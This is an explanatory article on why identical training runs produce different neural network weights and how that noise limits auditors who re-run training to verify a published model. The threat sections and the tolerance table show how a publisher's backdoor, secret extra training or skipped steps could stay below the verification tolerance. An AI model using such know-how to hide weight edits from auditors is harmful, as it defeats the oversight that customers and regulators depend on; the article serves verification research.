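# Run-to-run divergence in neural network training and whether it can hide deliberate weight edits

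## Checking released weights by training again

Training a neural network twice with the same code, data and settings usually produces different weights. This run-to-run divergence makes it harder to check where a published model came from by repeating the training and comparing the results. The checker has to allow some difference between the two, and a deliberate change to the model may be small enough to fall within that allowance.

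### Weights, steps, seeds and hashes

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a long list of numbers, the weights. Small image classifiers have a few hundred thousand of them; large language models have billions. Training starts from random weights and improves them in steps. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples, measures how badly the current weights do on it (the loss), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one step as

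$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{i-1}$$

where $W_i$ is the whole list of weights after step $i$, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. They trained a small image classifier called ResNet-20 for 200 passes through its data at 390 steps a pass, 78,000 steps in all. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a difference that enters early passes into everything that follows.

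Training uses randomness in at least two places, to set the initial weights and to order the examples. Programs draw both from a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same initial weights and order. A run is one complete execution of the training procedure, from initial to final weights. Most runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the state at a given step from which training can resume.

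A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold the same billion weights by comparing 32 bytes. But they cannot use hashes to measure how close two models are, because a copy with one weight off in its eighth digit fails the comparison just as a completely different model does.

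### The check and the threat

Suppose a publisher releases final weights $W$ together with the training code, the data and the seeds. A verifier runs the code again, obtains weights $W'$, and accepts the release if

$$d(W, W') \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure, and the tolerance $\delta$ is the largest difference that the verifier will attribute to honest causes. Jia and colleagues use this rule for the stretches between checkpoints, but the rule does not depend on the length of the stretch, so a verifier can also apply it to a whole run.

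Both customers and states might want such a check. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that pays a company to adapt a large language model to its own teaching material. The company could slip in examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger), or stop early to save money. An outside auditor repeats the training and looks for a discrepancy. For agreements between states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a data centre operator gives its full training record to a second data centre that both sides trust, which then re-runs parts of the training to confirm the model's architecture, settings and data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in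 *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights.

The threat is a weight edit, meaning a change to the weights that the declared procedure did not produce. A publisher can make one after training has finished. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives a simple case, a developer who trains on the permitted data, secretly continues for further steps on data it has scraped itself, and deploys the second model. Or the edit can happen in the middle of a run, between two otherwise honest steps. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has a formal definition that covers this case:

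$$I_f(\tau) = \left|\{\, i : (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) \neq f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) \,\}\right|$$

Here $f$ is the declared training function, $\theta_i$ the weights at step $i$, $s_i$ the other state that training carries forward, and $d_i$ the data for that step. $I_f(\tau)$ counts the steps in the record $\tau$ whose outcome differs from the output of $f$. It is zero for an honest run if $f$ always returns the same output for the same inputs. Otherwise, honest steps also count as invalid, and the strict "not equal" must be replaced with a tolerance. The check doesn't detect harmful data that the publisher declares, because an honest rerun would reproduce its effects.

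### Measuring the difference

The usual distance between two sets of weights is the L2 distance, ordinary straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per weight. Subtract one list from the other, square each difference, add the squares and take the square root:

$$\|W - W'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (w_j - w'_j)^2}$$

If a toy model has published weights (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and a rerun produces (0.53, −0.24, 0.10), the weights differ by 0.03, 0.04 and 0, and the L2 distance is 0.05.

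Whether an L2 distance of 0.05 is large depends on the model. Jia and colleagues found an average L2 distance of 71.4 between independently trained copies of ResNet-20, and 58.2 between copies of the much deeper ResNet-50 on a harder task, so raw distances are not comparable across architectures. Relative L2 distance divides the distance by the norm of the reference weights (their L2 distance from zero). In the toy case, the norm is about 0.55, so the relative distance is about 0.09, or 9 per cent. Two sets of weights with equal norms and unrelated directions have a relative distance of about 1.41, the square root of two.

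Some papers divide the error by something other than the norm of the weights. Jia and colleagues divide by the distance between independently trained models. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) re-runs short segments of training and divides by how far the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0.5 can therefore mean half the norm of the weights, half the distance between independently trained models, or half the distance the weights moved during a segment.

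A verifier can also compare the models' outputs instead of their weights, by giving both models the same inputs and measuring how far apart the outputs are. The two methods can give quite different results for the same pair of models. Srivastava and colleagues found that, averaged over ten pairs, a new data order put the weights 133.2 apart, while a change of GPU type (the GPU is the processor that does the arithmetic) put them 1.1 apart, a ratio of about 120. The same two changes put the outputs 5.3 and 0.26 apart, a ratio of about 20.

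*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a behavioural test to catch a developer who secretly continues training a model after it has been checked. The verifier queries the deployed model on a secret set of inputs and requires its output probabilities to match those of the checked model within a tolerance. The test has the advantage of not needing access to the deployed weights, but it is poorly suited to backdoors, because a backdoor affects the output only when the input contains a trigger, which the verifier does not know. Comparing the weights reveals every altered number but does not show what the alteration does.

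### False alarms and misses

Setting $\delta = 0$ means comparing hashes. This check is ideal when training repeats exactly, but otherwise it rejects honest publishers. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version and seed. The final weights differed by GPU type because the processors add up long sums in different orders and round differently. An auditor using this check on a different type of GPU from the trainer's would have wrongly accused the trainer.

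Raising $\delta$ avoids rejecting honest models (false alarms) but can let edited ones through (misses). This tradeoff depends on how an edit combines with the reproduction noise, which is the difference between honest runs. In a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras an edit of length $e$ on top of noise of length $n$ puts the two models about $\sqrt{n^2 + e^2}$ apart. An edit much smaller than the noise therefore barely changes the distance.

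Srivastava and colleagues report a mean L2 distance of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.07, when the GPU type changes. This example assumes that distances for honest models follow a bell curve and that a dishonest publisher adds an edit of length 0.5, a little under half the mean distance. Out of 1,000 honest models and 1,000 edited ones, the verifier would make roughly the following errors.

| Tolerance δ | False alarms (honest models rejected) | Misses (edited models accepted) |
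|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 500 | 43 |
| 1.2 | 77 | 448 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 924 |

No tolerance in the table reliably catches this edit without also rejecting honest publishers. At 1.3 the verifier almost never accuses an honest publisher, but it also almost never catches the edit. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general terms, with a stricter check catching more attackers and rejecting more honest work. A false alarm is an accusation of tampering, which could end in legal action in the setting Srivastava and colleagues consider, so a verifier has good reason to prefer the looser tolerances in the lower rows. An edit of length 3, by contrast, would put the models about 3.2 apart and fail at any of these tolerances.

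How a verifier should choose $\delta$ from honest reruns is a separate question, but no choice of $\delta$ improves both columns at once. To improve both, the verifier needs less noise or a measure on which the edit stands out more.

### Four comparisons with different amounts of noise

The amount of noise depends heavily on what the verifier holds fixed.

If the publisher has not released the seeds, the verifier starts from different initial weights and uses a different data order, so comparing weights is nearly useless. Jia and colleagues treat the distance between two such models, the 71.4 above, as the distance expected between models from unrelated parties, and they require $\delta$ to stay below it. Nguyen and colleagues claim that direct recomputation cannot validate a training run, because two runs from different random initial weights end at different, equally valid parameters. Their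 argument holds when the seeds are unknown, but releasing the seeds removes most of the problem, leaving only the noise from hardware and software.

**The same seeds on other hardware.** The initial weights and data order match in this case, so the remaining differences come from nondeterminism, which makes runs differ even when code, data and seeds are the same. Srivastava and colleagues measured a distance of 1.1 under these conditions, less than 1 per cent of the distance that a new data order produced. Jia and colleagues also held initial weights and batch order fixed, but their full reruns of ResNet-20 differed by about 68 in L2, or 0.955 of the distance between unrelated models. The two results do not contradict each other, because Jia and colleagues trained a different network for a different length of time, but they show that a verifier cannot count on the noise being small. On top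 of noise of 68.2, an edit of length 5 would raise the distance to about 68.4, an increase smaller than the variation of about 0.3 in the measured figure itself.

A publisher that shares its seed could still have trained under many seeds and released whichever result it liked best. Choi and colleagues propose a method for a trainer to commit verifiably to a seed beforehand, which can help guard against this.

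**The same seeds on the same hardware.** On a single GPU type, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical results on every run, so a hash comparison would have been enough. Identical results also require software that fixes the order of its operations. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution at larger scale in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took a released language model with a billion weights and pretrained it twice more from its own seed on their own GPUs, after confirming that the initial weights matched bit for bit. They then gave the original and both reruns the same safety training and measured how often each complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals.

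Their score is a correlation across prompts, corrected for sampling noise, where 1 means that two models give way on the same prompts to the same degree. Models built on the same pretraining run scored 0.985, and models from runs with different seeds scored 0.814. The two reruns, with the same seed and the same kind of hardware, scored 0.851 with each other, and 0.839 and 0.842 with the original, which other people had trained on other machines. In that experiment, sharing the seed made the models only slightly more alike, and sharing the hardware added no detectable similarity. These figures describe the behaviour of one model on one kind of prompt and do not translate into an L2 distance. They do show that a verifier can copy the recipe faithfully and still get a model that, on some inputs, differs from the original almost as much as one trained from a different seed.

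The verifier can instead load one of the publisher's saved checkpoints, repeat a limited number of declared steps, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Noise then has little time to build up. In experiments with ResNet-20, Jia and colleagues measured an error of 0.001 after repeating a single step, compared with 0.955 on the same scale for the full rerun.

Longer segments are noisier, so they need a larger tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues replayed segments of 50 steps and set $\delta$ at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest replays, with a small minimum. For their convolutional image classifiers, whose GPU operations do not repeat exactly, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance that the segment covered. With a tolerance of 0.65, the check accepted a segment with an error of 0.58 in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. Replay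 also covers only the segments that the verifier picks. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that, in their runs, a verifier replaying ten segments would have a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of picking the one segment in which a trainer had planted a backdoor.

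## Where numerical differences enter a training run

In theory, two runs with the same seeds perform the same calculation, so any difference between their final weights must come from the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions and the chip's rounding rules.

### Rounding and the order of addition

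A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. In a toy format with three significant digits, the result of adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 depends on the order. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 makes 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 makes the exact sum, 100.8, which rounds to 101.

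Floating-point addition is not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ may not equal $a+(b+c)$. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within about $10^{-16}$ of zero.

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Of the 16-bit formats, FP16 keeps 11 and BF16 keeps 8. Just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.00000012 apart in FP32, 0.00098 apart in FP16 and 0.0078 apart in BF16. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores as roughly 1.00012004 and both 16-bit formats store as exactly 1. The order of addition also matters more in the 16-bit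 formats. In BF16, adding 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 from left to right gives 1, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. In FP32, the two orders agree to about seven digits.

GPUs reduce the problem by mixing formats. They multiply 16-bit numbers, keep the running total in FP32, and round back to 16 bits when they store the result. This rounding usually erases a tiny difference between two totals. But if the totals fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 values, they round to different BF16 values, and a difference in the seventh digit becomes a difference in the third.

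### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, which turns a batch of examples into predictions. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Each operation is carried out by a small GPU program called a kernel, and the mathematics library has several kernels for the same multiplication. These kernels divide the matrices into different tiles, so they add the products in different orders. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains that the library normally selects a kernel by fixed rules based on the matrix shapes, number format and library version. Some frameworks can instead time several algorithms and keep the fastest, which is called autotuning. Timings vary slightly, so two runs on the same machine may use different algorithms.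 *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that the frameworks' documentation lists autotuning as a source of nondeterminism.

When the matrices are too small to occupy the whole GPU, a kernel may divide each long sum among several processor cores and combine the partial totals at the end. The number of examples in the batch can therefore change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. It also multiplied one row of a matrix by a second matrix, first alone and then together with the other rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of products as large as a million.

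A training recipe fixes the batch size, but a verifier with a different number of GPUs may have to give each GPU a different share of the batch. Cankaya's tests on language models suggest that the effect on the model's output depends on the length of the text. Adding other texts to a batch generally changed the output for the first text, though the content of the added texts never mattered. When the model processed a whole text at once, as it does in training, the effect disappeared above about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), because the library then used the same kernels at every batch size.

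Below the kernel, circuits called matrix units multiply and add small blocks of numbers in an order and with a rounding rule fixed in the hardware. Other circuits use lookup tables to approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya found that on NVIDIA chips these approximations give the same result every time but can differ from the correctly rounded value by two units in the last digit. The tables differ between chip architectures.

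The backward pass then computes the gradient. The order of addition can change between two repetitions on the same machine because of atomic additions, in which many cores add their contributions to one memory location, each as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that every contribution is counted, but the order depends on which core finishes first. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic additions. Their one common use in language models is in the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to the others).

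In a run on many GPUs, each GPU computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the system then adds these gradients together in another long sum whose order can change. Chang and colleagues name these sums and the backward pass of attention as the parts of their training that no seed controlled. Some systems do fix the order. Thinking Machines Lab reports that sums performed inside NVIDIA's network switches repeat exactly on Blackwell chips, and on Hopper chips with recent software. The basic update then changes each weight separately, so it involves no long sum and only carries existing differences into the next step.

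### Repeating on one machine and moving to another

Only some of these sources make two runs on the same machine differ. The others cause differences only when the chip or software changes.

| Source | Varies between repetitions on one machine? | Also changes with |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Yes | Kernel, chip type |
| Kernel choice by autotuning | Possibly | Chip type, software version |
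| Kernel choice by fixed rules | No | Matrix shapes, chip type, software version |
| Division of a sum among cores | No, unless the kernel uses atomic additions | Batch size, kernel |
| Gradient sum across GPUs | On some systems | Number of GPUs, network, software version |
| Rounding inside matrix units | No | Chip type |
| Exponentials, reciprocals, roots | No | Chip type, mathematics library |

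Cankaya tested the "No" entries on language models that were already trained. When the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of layers across GPUs matched, repeated calculations gave identical bits, even on cards rented from two cloud providers. The one exception was a kernel for compressed weights that used atomic additions. Placing whole layers on separate GPUs changed nothing, since passing a result along involves no addition. A major library update moved the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. These tests covered only the forward pass, so they don't rule out variation in training.

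"Chip type" also has to mean the exact product. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a language model with 1.7 billion weights on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, two NVIDIA GPUs of the same architecture, with the same software and requests. The server used batch-invariant kernels, which remove the effect of batch size, but the generated tokens still differed in about 58 per cent of calls. Accuracy differed by at most 0.01 in any configuration, so a verifier who looked only at scores would have missed the different tokens.

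### Undocumented rounding in matrix units

A matrix unit computes

$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell b_\ell + c$$

where $c$ is the running total so far. Manufacturers do not publish how their units round this sum. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, worked out the rules for three generations of AMD data-centre chips by feeding in numbers for which different rules give different answers. They then wrote a software model of each unit and compared it with the real chip on random inputs. Where the two disagreed, they looked for the missing rule. The model of the MI300 series, the newest they tested, needed four rounds of revision. After that it matched the chip on all 10 million random inputs in each 16-bit format.

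Their results, together with earlier measurements of NVIDIA chips that they cite, give the following rules for 16-bit inputs.

| Chip | Products added together | Rounding |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI100 | 4 (FP16) or 2 (BF16) | Exact sum, then one rounding to the nearest value |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, or 2 for some BF16 instructions | To the nearest value after every addition, in pairs |
| AMD MI300A, MI300X | 8 | Drops digits past the 24th binary place, adds the running total last, rounds to the nearest value |
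| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | Keeps 24 binary places, then rounds toward zero |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | Keeps 25 binary places, then rounds toward zero |

Even a single addition can give different results under these rules. Suppose the running total is 1 and the only product is $1.5u$, where $u$ is the gap between 1 and the next larger FP32 number. The exact answer is halfway between $1+u$ and $1+2u$. All the AMD units return $1+2u$, because they round to the nearest value and break ties by choosing the one whose last digit is even. The NVIDIA units truncate and return $1+u$. Because only two numbers are added, the order of addition does not cause this difference, and a verifier cannot remove it by choosing another kernel.

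Results also differ between the AMD generations. When summing the products 1, $1.5u$ and $1.5u$ in that order, an MI100 returns the exact sum, $1+3u$. An MI210 rounds to $1+2u$ after the first addition and to $1+4u$ after the second.

Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make different devices produce the same bits. Their own models reproduce each unit's output exactly, but only by simulating the unit in ordinary software. They tested the effect of these differences on an iterative signal-processing algorithm, not on neural network training. The choice of chip changed the answer by too little to see on the main plot, but they caution that another input could behave differently. The evidence is therefore strong that chips in current use round differently, but much weaker on how much this adds to the noise from other sources.

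### Randomness that a seed controls

None of the sources above involves a random-number generator, so fixing a seed has no effect on them. Seeds control the initial weights, the order of the examples, random changes to the data (such as cropping images), and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

Fixing only some of the seeds does little to reduce variance between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test* (2023) trained thousands of small image classifiers with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and image alterations. When training lasted a single pass through the data, varying one seed produced 25 to 40 per cent less variance in accuracy than varying all three. In full-length runs, varying one seed produced as much variance as varying all three. With all three fixed, training in that set-up repeated exactly. *Nondeterminism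 and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* found similar effects from every source of variation it tested, even a one-bit change in the initial weights.

Chang and colleagues checked the same point on language models with a billion weights. They trained one model that shared only its initial weights with a released run, and another that shared only its data order. They then used the correlation described earlier to compare which jailbreak prompts worked on each model. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared one of the two factors and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. A publisher that releases its initial weights but not its data order therefore gives the verifier almost no help.

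Some of the effect of data order also comes from rounding. In *Randomness In Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained ten small classifiers on Google's TPU, a processor that repeats its calculations exactly. Every batch contained all 50,000 training images, and only their order varied. Mathematically, the order within a batch cannot matter, because the gradient is a sum over all the images. The trained models still disagreed on some test images, because reordering the images changed the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

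### How much tooling noise matters in image classifiers

That experiment was a small part of the first study to compare this kind of noise across several types of hardware. Zhuang and colleagues distinguished algorithmic noise, which seeds control, from implementation noise, which comes from the hardware and software. They trained the same networks with both kinds of noise, with each kind alone, and with neither. They isolated implementation noise by fixing every seed and leaving the software in its normal mode, and algorithmic noise by varying the seeds and turning on the framework's deterministic mode. They usually trained ten models per condition, or five on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

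On the largest task tested, implementation noise had nearly the same effect as new seeds. Two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet with identical seeds gave different answers on 14.68 per cent of test images, a measure called prediction churn. With different seeds and deterministic tools, churn was 14.89 per cent. Mean accuracy was almost identical in the two conditions, at 76.60 and 76.61 per cent, despite this disagreement between individual models. With both kinds of noise present, churn was about the same as with either alone, or slightly higher, so a verifier may see hardly any improvement until both are eliminated.

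Network design also affected how much runs varied. The accuracy of a small network without batch normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising training, varied by 0.86 percentage points between runs, and adding batch normalisation cut this to 0.30. Among the GPUs, the V100 produced the most implementation noise and had the most cores. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that more parallel work causes more noise, but a handful of chips is too few to establish that.

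The same study also found that noise affects some classes and groups much more than others. For a ResNet-18 classifier, the accuracy of the most variable class had a standard deviation 4 times that of overall accuracy on a task with 10 classes, and 23 times on a task with 100. Part of this is because each class has fewer test images than the whole set. In the 100-class task, each class has 100 of the 10,000 images. If images flipped between right and wrong independently, the standard deviation for a single class would be 10 times that of overall accuracy. The same calculation gives about 3 for the 10-class task, close to the measured 4.

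Implementation noise alone made a classifier's error rates unstable for small groups in photographs of celebrities. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.214 percentage points for older people and 0.090 for everyone. The standard deviation of the false negative rate was 1.61 points for men and 0.445 overall. Men with the attribute the classifier was looking for made up only 0.8 per cent of the training data. The counting effect probably contributes, but whatever the cause, an honest rerun can match the overall accuracy to within a tenth of a point and still differ noticeably on a rare group. A verifier therefore needs a separate, larger tolerance for comparisons on small groups. *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) later fixed the seeds, compared different types of hardware, and again found unequal effects between groups.

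Zhuang and colleagues used GPUs introduced between 2016 and 2018, and they did not study training spread over many machines. Their percentages come from image classifiers of that period. They could not measure the summing of gradients across GPUs, which large language models depend on.

### The first step of a language model

In a more recent measurement, Chang and colleagues started three runs of their billion-weight model from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. Two ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same GPU model. After the first step, all three runs differed from one another in 93 to 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights, at a relative L2 distance of 0.0000025. The training log printed the loss to only four digits, so the printed values did not differ until between step 7 and step 26. Chang and colleagues suspect the atomic additions in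 the backward pass of attention, but they did not isolate the cause.

This is consistent with the exact repetition that Cankaya observed, since those tests involved no backward pass. It is also consistent with the identical training runs of Srivastava and colleagues, because Chang and colleagues did not use any setting that fixes the order of additions.

Moving to another machine added very little divergence. After 100 steps, the runs on separate machines were 2 to 7 per cent further apart than the two on the same machine. Another comparison, with a smaller model of 150 million weights, also changed the GPU type. After 1,250 steps, two runs on the researchers' H200 GPUs were a relative distance of 1.12 apart. One of them was 1.15 from the released model, which other people had trained on a different type of GPU, and 1.41 from released models with other seeds. With this software, a verifier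 who used the publisher's exact hardware would have removed only a small part of the noise.

The full billion-weight runs ended almost as far apart as runs with different seeds. After 69,369 steps, the first rerun was at a relative distance of 1.34 from the original, compared with 1.42 for two released runs with different seeds. The two reruns, which shared hardware and software, were 1.32 apart.

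## How a tiny difference grows during training

Training must enlarge the differences that rounding introduces, because rounding alone cannot account for the gap between two finished runs. In the same-seed runs of Chang and colleagues, the relative distance was 0.0000025 after one step and 1.32 at the end. If each of the 69,369 steps had added 0.0000025, always in the same direction, the total would have been only about 0.17.

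### The linear picture

Take a model with a single weight $w$ and loss $L(w)$, and a rerun whose weight is off by a small amount $\delta$. One training step moves them to

$$w - \eta L'(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (w + \delta) - \eta L'(w + \delta)$$

where $L'$ is the slope of the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. The new difference is $\delta - \eta\,[L'(w+\delta) - L'(w)]$. For a small $\delta$, the change in slope is about $h\delta$, where $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. So

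$$\delta_{\text{next}} \approx (1 - \eta h)\,\delta$$

After $t$ steps at constant curvature $h$ and learning rate $\eta$, the difference is $(1-\eta h)^t$ times its initial value. It shrinks if $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2. If $\eta h$ is above 2, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley so far that the two runs land further apart on the other side. The difference also grows if $h$ is negative, as on top of a ridge, where runs on opposite sides move away from each other.

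With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting difference of 0.0000001, the rule gives these results:

| Curvature h | Multiplier per step | Difference after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Effectively zero |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.000000000003 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 0.0014 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.0014 |

Raising the curvature from 19 to 21 makes the difference grow 14,000-fold instead of vanishing. If each step multiplies the size of the difference by 1.1, a difference in the seventh decimal place reaches 1 after about 170 steps.

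A real network has millions or billions of weights, so the rule becomes $\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss at step $t$. Each principal direction of $H_t$ has its own curvature and therefore its own multiplier. A single direction whose multiplier is larger than 1 in absolute value is enough to make two runs diverge, because rounding errors almost always have some component along it.

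This picture is incomplete. In a valley with constant curvature, the same multiplier applies to the distance between the weight and the bottom of the valley. An $\eta h$ above 2 would therefore make the loss grow without bound, yet real runs separate while their loss falls. The approximation also holds only while the difference is small, and it assumes the difference is introduced once, whereas rounding adds a little more at every step. Most training programs also update the weights using a running average of past gradients, so a difference can persist in that average as well as in the weights.

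### A change of one bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make two runs diverge. They trained ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. For each source of variation, they trained 100 models and kept every other seed fixed. They switched off the GPU library's nondeterminism except when testing it. Each model trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

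They then removed all of these sources and, before training, changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent.

| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random image alterations | 0.23 | 10.7% |
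| GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations have an uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. A one-bit change had almost the same effect as drawing new initial weights. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any change to the weights, however small, will produce at least this much variation.

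In one pair of models, accuracy after the first epoch was 25.74 per cent for one and 25.56 for the other. The gap grew from 0.18 points to 2.33 after the second epoch and 10.42 after the third, roughly 300 steps into training. By the end it had shrunk to about 0.1 points, with both models near 90 per cent. Accuracy rises steeply in the first epochs, so a small lead or lag produces a large gap. These figures also come from a single pair. The divergence is not visible in the final accuracies, since a typical pair of finished models still disagreed on a tenth of the test images.

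The paper gives two sizes for the one-bit change, about $6 \times 10^{-11}$ in the introduction and about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ in the description of the experiment. Both can be correct, because the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers depends on their magnitude. The worked example changes a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and near that value the gap is $4.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The smaller figure matches the gap for weights with magnitudes between about 0.0005 and 0.001.

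In models without a hidden layer, the one-bit change altered no test predictions. Their loss is convex, meaning its curvature is never negative, so the linear rule predicts no growth at a suitable learning rate. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised disagreement between pairs to 23.4 per cent.

The effect also appeared in a small language model, where pairs of models disagreed on 17.7 per cent of predictions after a one-bit change and 17.4 per cent when every source of randomness varied. For a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, the figures were 20.6 and 20.7 per cent. On handwritten digits, the one-bit change produced only about half as much disagreement as varying every source, 0.30 per cent compared with 0.56 per cent. Wider networks disagreed less overall, down to 3.8 per cent at eight times the normal width, but the one-bit change alone still produced nearly all of that disagreement.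 Summers and Dinneen also tried other optimisers, limits on the size of the gradient, and learning rates down to a quarter of the original, but none of these made training more stable.

### Rounding noise and the edge of stability

Unlike a single one-bit change, real rounding differences occur at every training step. Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022) imitated them in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* by rewriting the weight update. The ordinary update subtracts $\eta g$ from the weights, where $g$ is the gradient or its running average. Their version subtracts $(\eta/k) \times (kg)$, which is mathematically equal. But when $k$ is an odd number larger than 1, the extra division and multiplication can change the last bit of the result. A power of two would have no effect, because multiplying or dividing a binary floating-point number by it changes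 only the exponent.

They trained a 56-layer image classifier with six values of $k$ and six data orders, and removed all other randomness. Changing only $k$ gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.16 points on average. Changing only the data order gave 0.17, although it altered the gradient about 200 million times as much. Six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the result agrees with the single-bit experiment.

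Sun and colleagues first suspected the network's activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero where a tiny error can switch the gradient on or off. Replacing it with a smooth function left the spread almost unchanged, at 0.15 points. The learning rate did matter, as rounding differences shrank from step to step below a certain rate and grew above it, as the linear rule predicts. Summers and Dinneen cut the learning rate fourfold on a different network, but that was probably too small a change to reach such a threshold.

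The experiments do not explain how differences can grow without the loss exploding. Sun and colleagues connect this to the edge of stability. In classical theory, gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, stays below $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1. Earlier experiments they cite found that when gradient descent trains a neural network, sharpness rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, then oscillates slightly above it while the loss continues to fall.

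At that level, the multiplier in the sharpest direction is slightly below −1, so small differences in that direction grow. This growth then changes the curvature. In the simplified one-layer network that Sun and colleagues analysed, the largest stable learning rate depends on whether the neurons are firmly on, firmly off or near their switching point. If the rate is too large near the switching point, the weights are pushed away, often into a region where the same rate is stable. The data can later push them back, and the cycle repeats. They call this a restrained instability because it never grows without limit, but it still amplifies rounding errors each time it occurs.

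In their measurements on full-sized classifiers, the distance between runs rises quickly and then levels off, which fits this account. The mathematics covers much simpler networks, though, so the edge of stability is a plausible mechanism for run-to-run divergence but has not been shown to cause all of it. Negative curvature can also separate runs, and does so without raising the loss.

### When training is most sensitive

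Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitivity changes over the course of a run. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of the copy.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and arithmetic that repeats exactly.
4. Compare the two final networks.

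Without a perturbation, the two networks were identical after training, so any difference between them must come from the perturbation. Kwok and colleagues set its size relative to the network's initial weights. They perturbed the weights in random directions and in the direction of one extra training step.

The main measure was the loss barrier, which is the most that the loss rises above the interpolated loss of the two endpoints along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, but whether the barrier is a good test of shared origin is a separate question.

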